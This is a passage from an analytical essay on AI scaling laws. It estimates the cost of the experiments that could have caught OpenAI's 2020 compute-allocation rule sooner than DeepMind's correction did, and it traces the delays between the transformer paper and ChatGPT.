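A forecast matters most when a budget is too large for an experiment and sales cannot yet justify it. OpenAI was in that position with GPT-4, which it finished training before it released ChatGPT.

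### Twenty-six months with the wrong rule

DeepMind's correction came 26 months after OpenAI published its allocation rule. Whether it could have come sooner depends partly on what the experiments cost.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models at nine fixed compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the budgets were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, training one model at each would take 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. Ten models per budget would take about 640 petaflop/s-days. If all of the study's roughly 400 runs had used these budgets, with about 44 at each, they would have taken about 2,850 petaflop/s-days. The runs for the training-curve method had no fixed budgets, and the longest of them may have added a good deal of compute.

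GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days in 2020, so OpenAI had enough compute for such a sweep that year. Cheaper tests were also possible:

| Test | Petaflop/s-days | Cost, if GPT-3 cost $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's nine budgets, 10 to 44 models at each | 640 to 2,850 | $0.9 million to $3.9 million |
| Two models at a tenth of GPT-3's compute, one sized by each rule | 730 | $1 million |
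| Nine budgets ending at 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 44 models at each | 25 | $34,000 |
| Two models at 10²¹ FLOP, one sized by each rule | 23 | $32,000 |

The low-compute tests might not have revealed the mistake. By the refitted formula, the two models at 10²¹ FLOP would differ in loss by only about 0.009 nats, less than the variation Kaplan and colleagues expected from chance alone, so they might well have dismissed the result. The small sweep ends at the largest budget that Porian and colleagues used in 2024. With OpenAI's original set-up, a sweep of that size gives the wrong exponent, so more runs of the same kind would have made people more confident in it.

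The pair of models trained with a tenth of GPT-3's compute would have been much more persuasive. At that budget, the 2020 rule gives a model of about 58 billion parameters and the refitted formula gives one of about 16 billion, and their losses would differ by nearly 0.03 nats. The smaller model would need about 320 billion tokens. OpenAI's January study used a dataset of only 23 billion tokens, but the dataset OpenAI assembled for GPT-3 was large enough.

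OpenAI may have seen too little to gain from a full sweep of training runs. A perfect split of compute between model size and training data would have saved about $2 million on GPT-3, and the sweep could have cost more than that. The correction was worth far more to the field as a whole, and to anyone planning a larger model or expecting many users. A sweep that costs a few million dollars is clearly worthwhile before a run that costs hundreds of millions.

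Confidence in the curve probably lengthened the delay too. Readers could easily take the accurate forecast of GPT-3's loss as support for everything in the 2020 paper, including its rule for splitting compute between parameters and text, which GPT-3 had not tested. That confidence made large runs easier to approve, but it also made testing the rule look like a waste of chips.

After the 2022 revision, the faulty constants from DeepMind's third method also stood for about two years, although checking them required no training runs, only losses that DeepMind had not released. Secrecy has since made such checks harder. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's losses took some consideration because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

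### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Nearly five and a half years passed between the transformer paper of June 2017 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That period includes several overlapping delays, and better forecasts would have helped with some more than others.

| Delay | Length | Could a better forecast have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the transformer to OpenAI's curves for it | 31 months | Partly |
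| From GPT-3 to similar models elsewhere | About 12 months | Partly |
| From the 2020 rule to its correction | 26 months | Yes |
| From GPT-3 to ChatGPT | 30 months | Very little |

Enough compute was available to fit the curves earlier. A standard run of the largest model in the 2020 study took about 14 petaflop/s-days, less than 1% of what AlphaGo Zero had used in 2017. A laboratory that took the Baidu results seriously could have started a similar study of transformers in 2018. It would still have needed a suitable text dataset and a version of the transformer that trained well at many sizes, so starting then might have saved about a year, though this is a guess.

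Once GPT-3 existed, a better forecast could have led other companies to start preparing similar models sooner, but it would not have made the preparation much shorter.

Correcting the allocation rule in 2020 would have helped less than the length of the delay suggests. GPT-3 used 1.64 times the compute it needed. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, ordinary progress in methods makes up a factor of that size in about six months. For Gopher, it would take between eight and nine months. The correction would also have made the models cheaper to run, which might have mattered more to a company trying to sell them.

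In the 30 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI worked largely on problems that the loss curves do not describe. It had to train its models to follow instructions and hold a conversation, using people's judgements of their answers. Gundlach and colleagues note that instruction training makes a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient, so the gain does not appear in a fit of loss against compute. Some of these ideas may also have needed larger models. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time with models as small as GPT-2. An earlier GPT-3 might therefore have led to an earlier ChatGPT, by giving researchers a model worth training this way.

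OpenAI also had to find out what people wanted. It sold programmers access to its models for more than two years before it released a chat interface to the public, and a more accurate loss curve would not have helped it find that product sooner.
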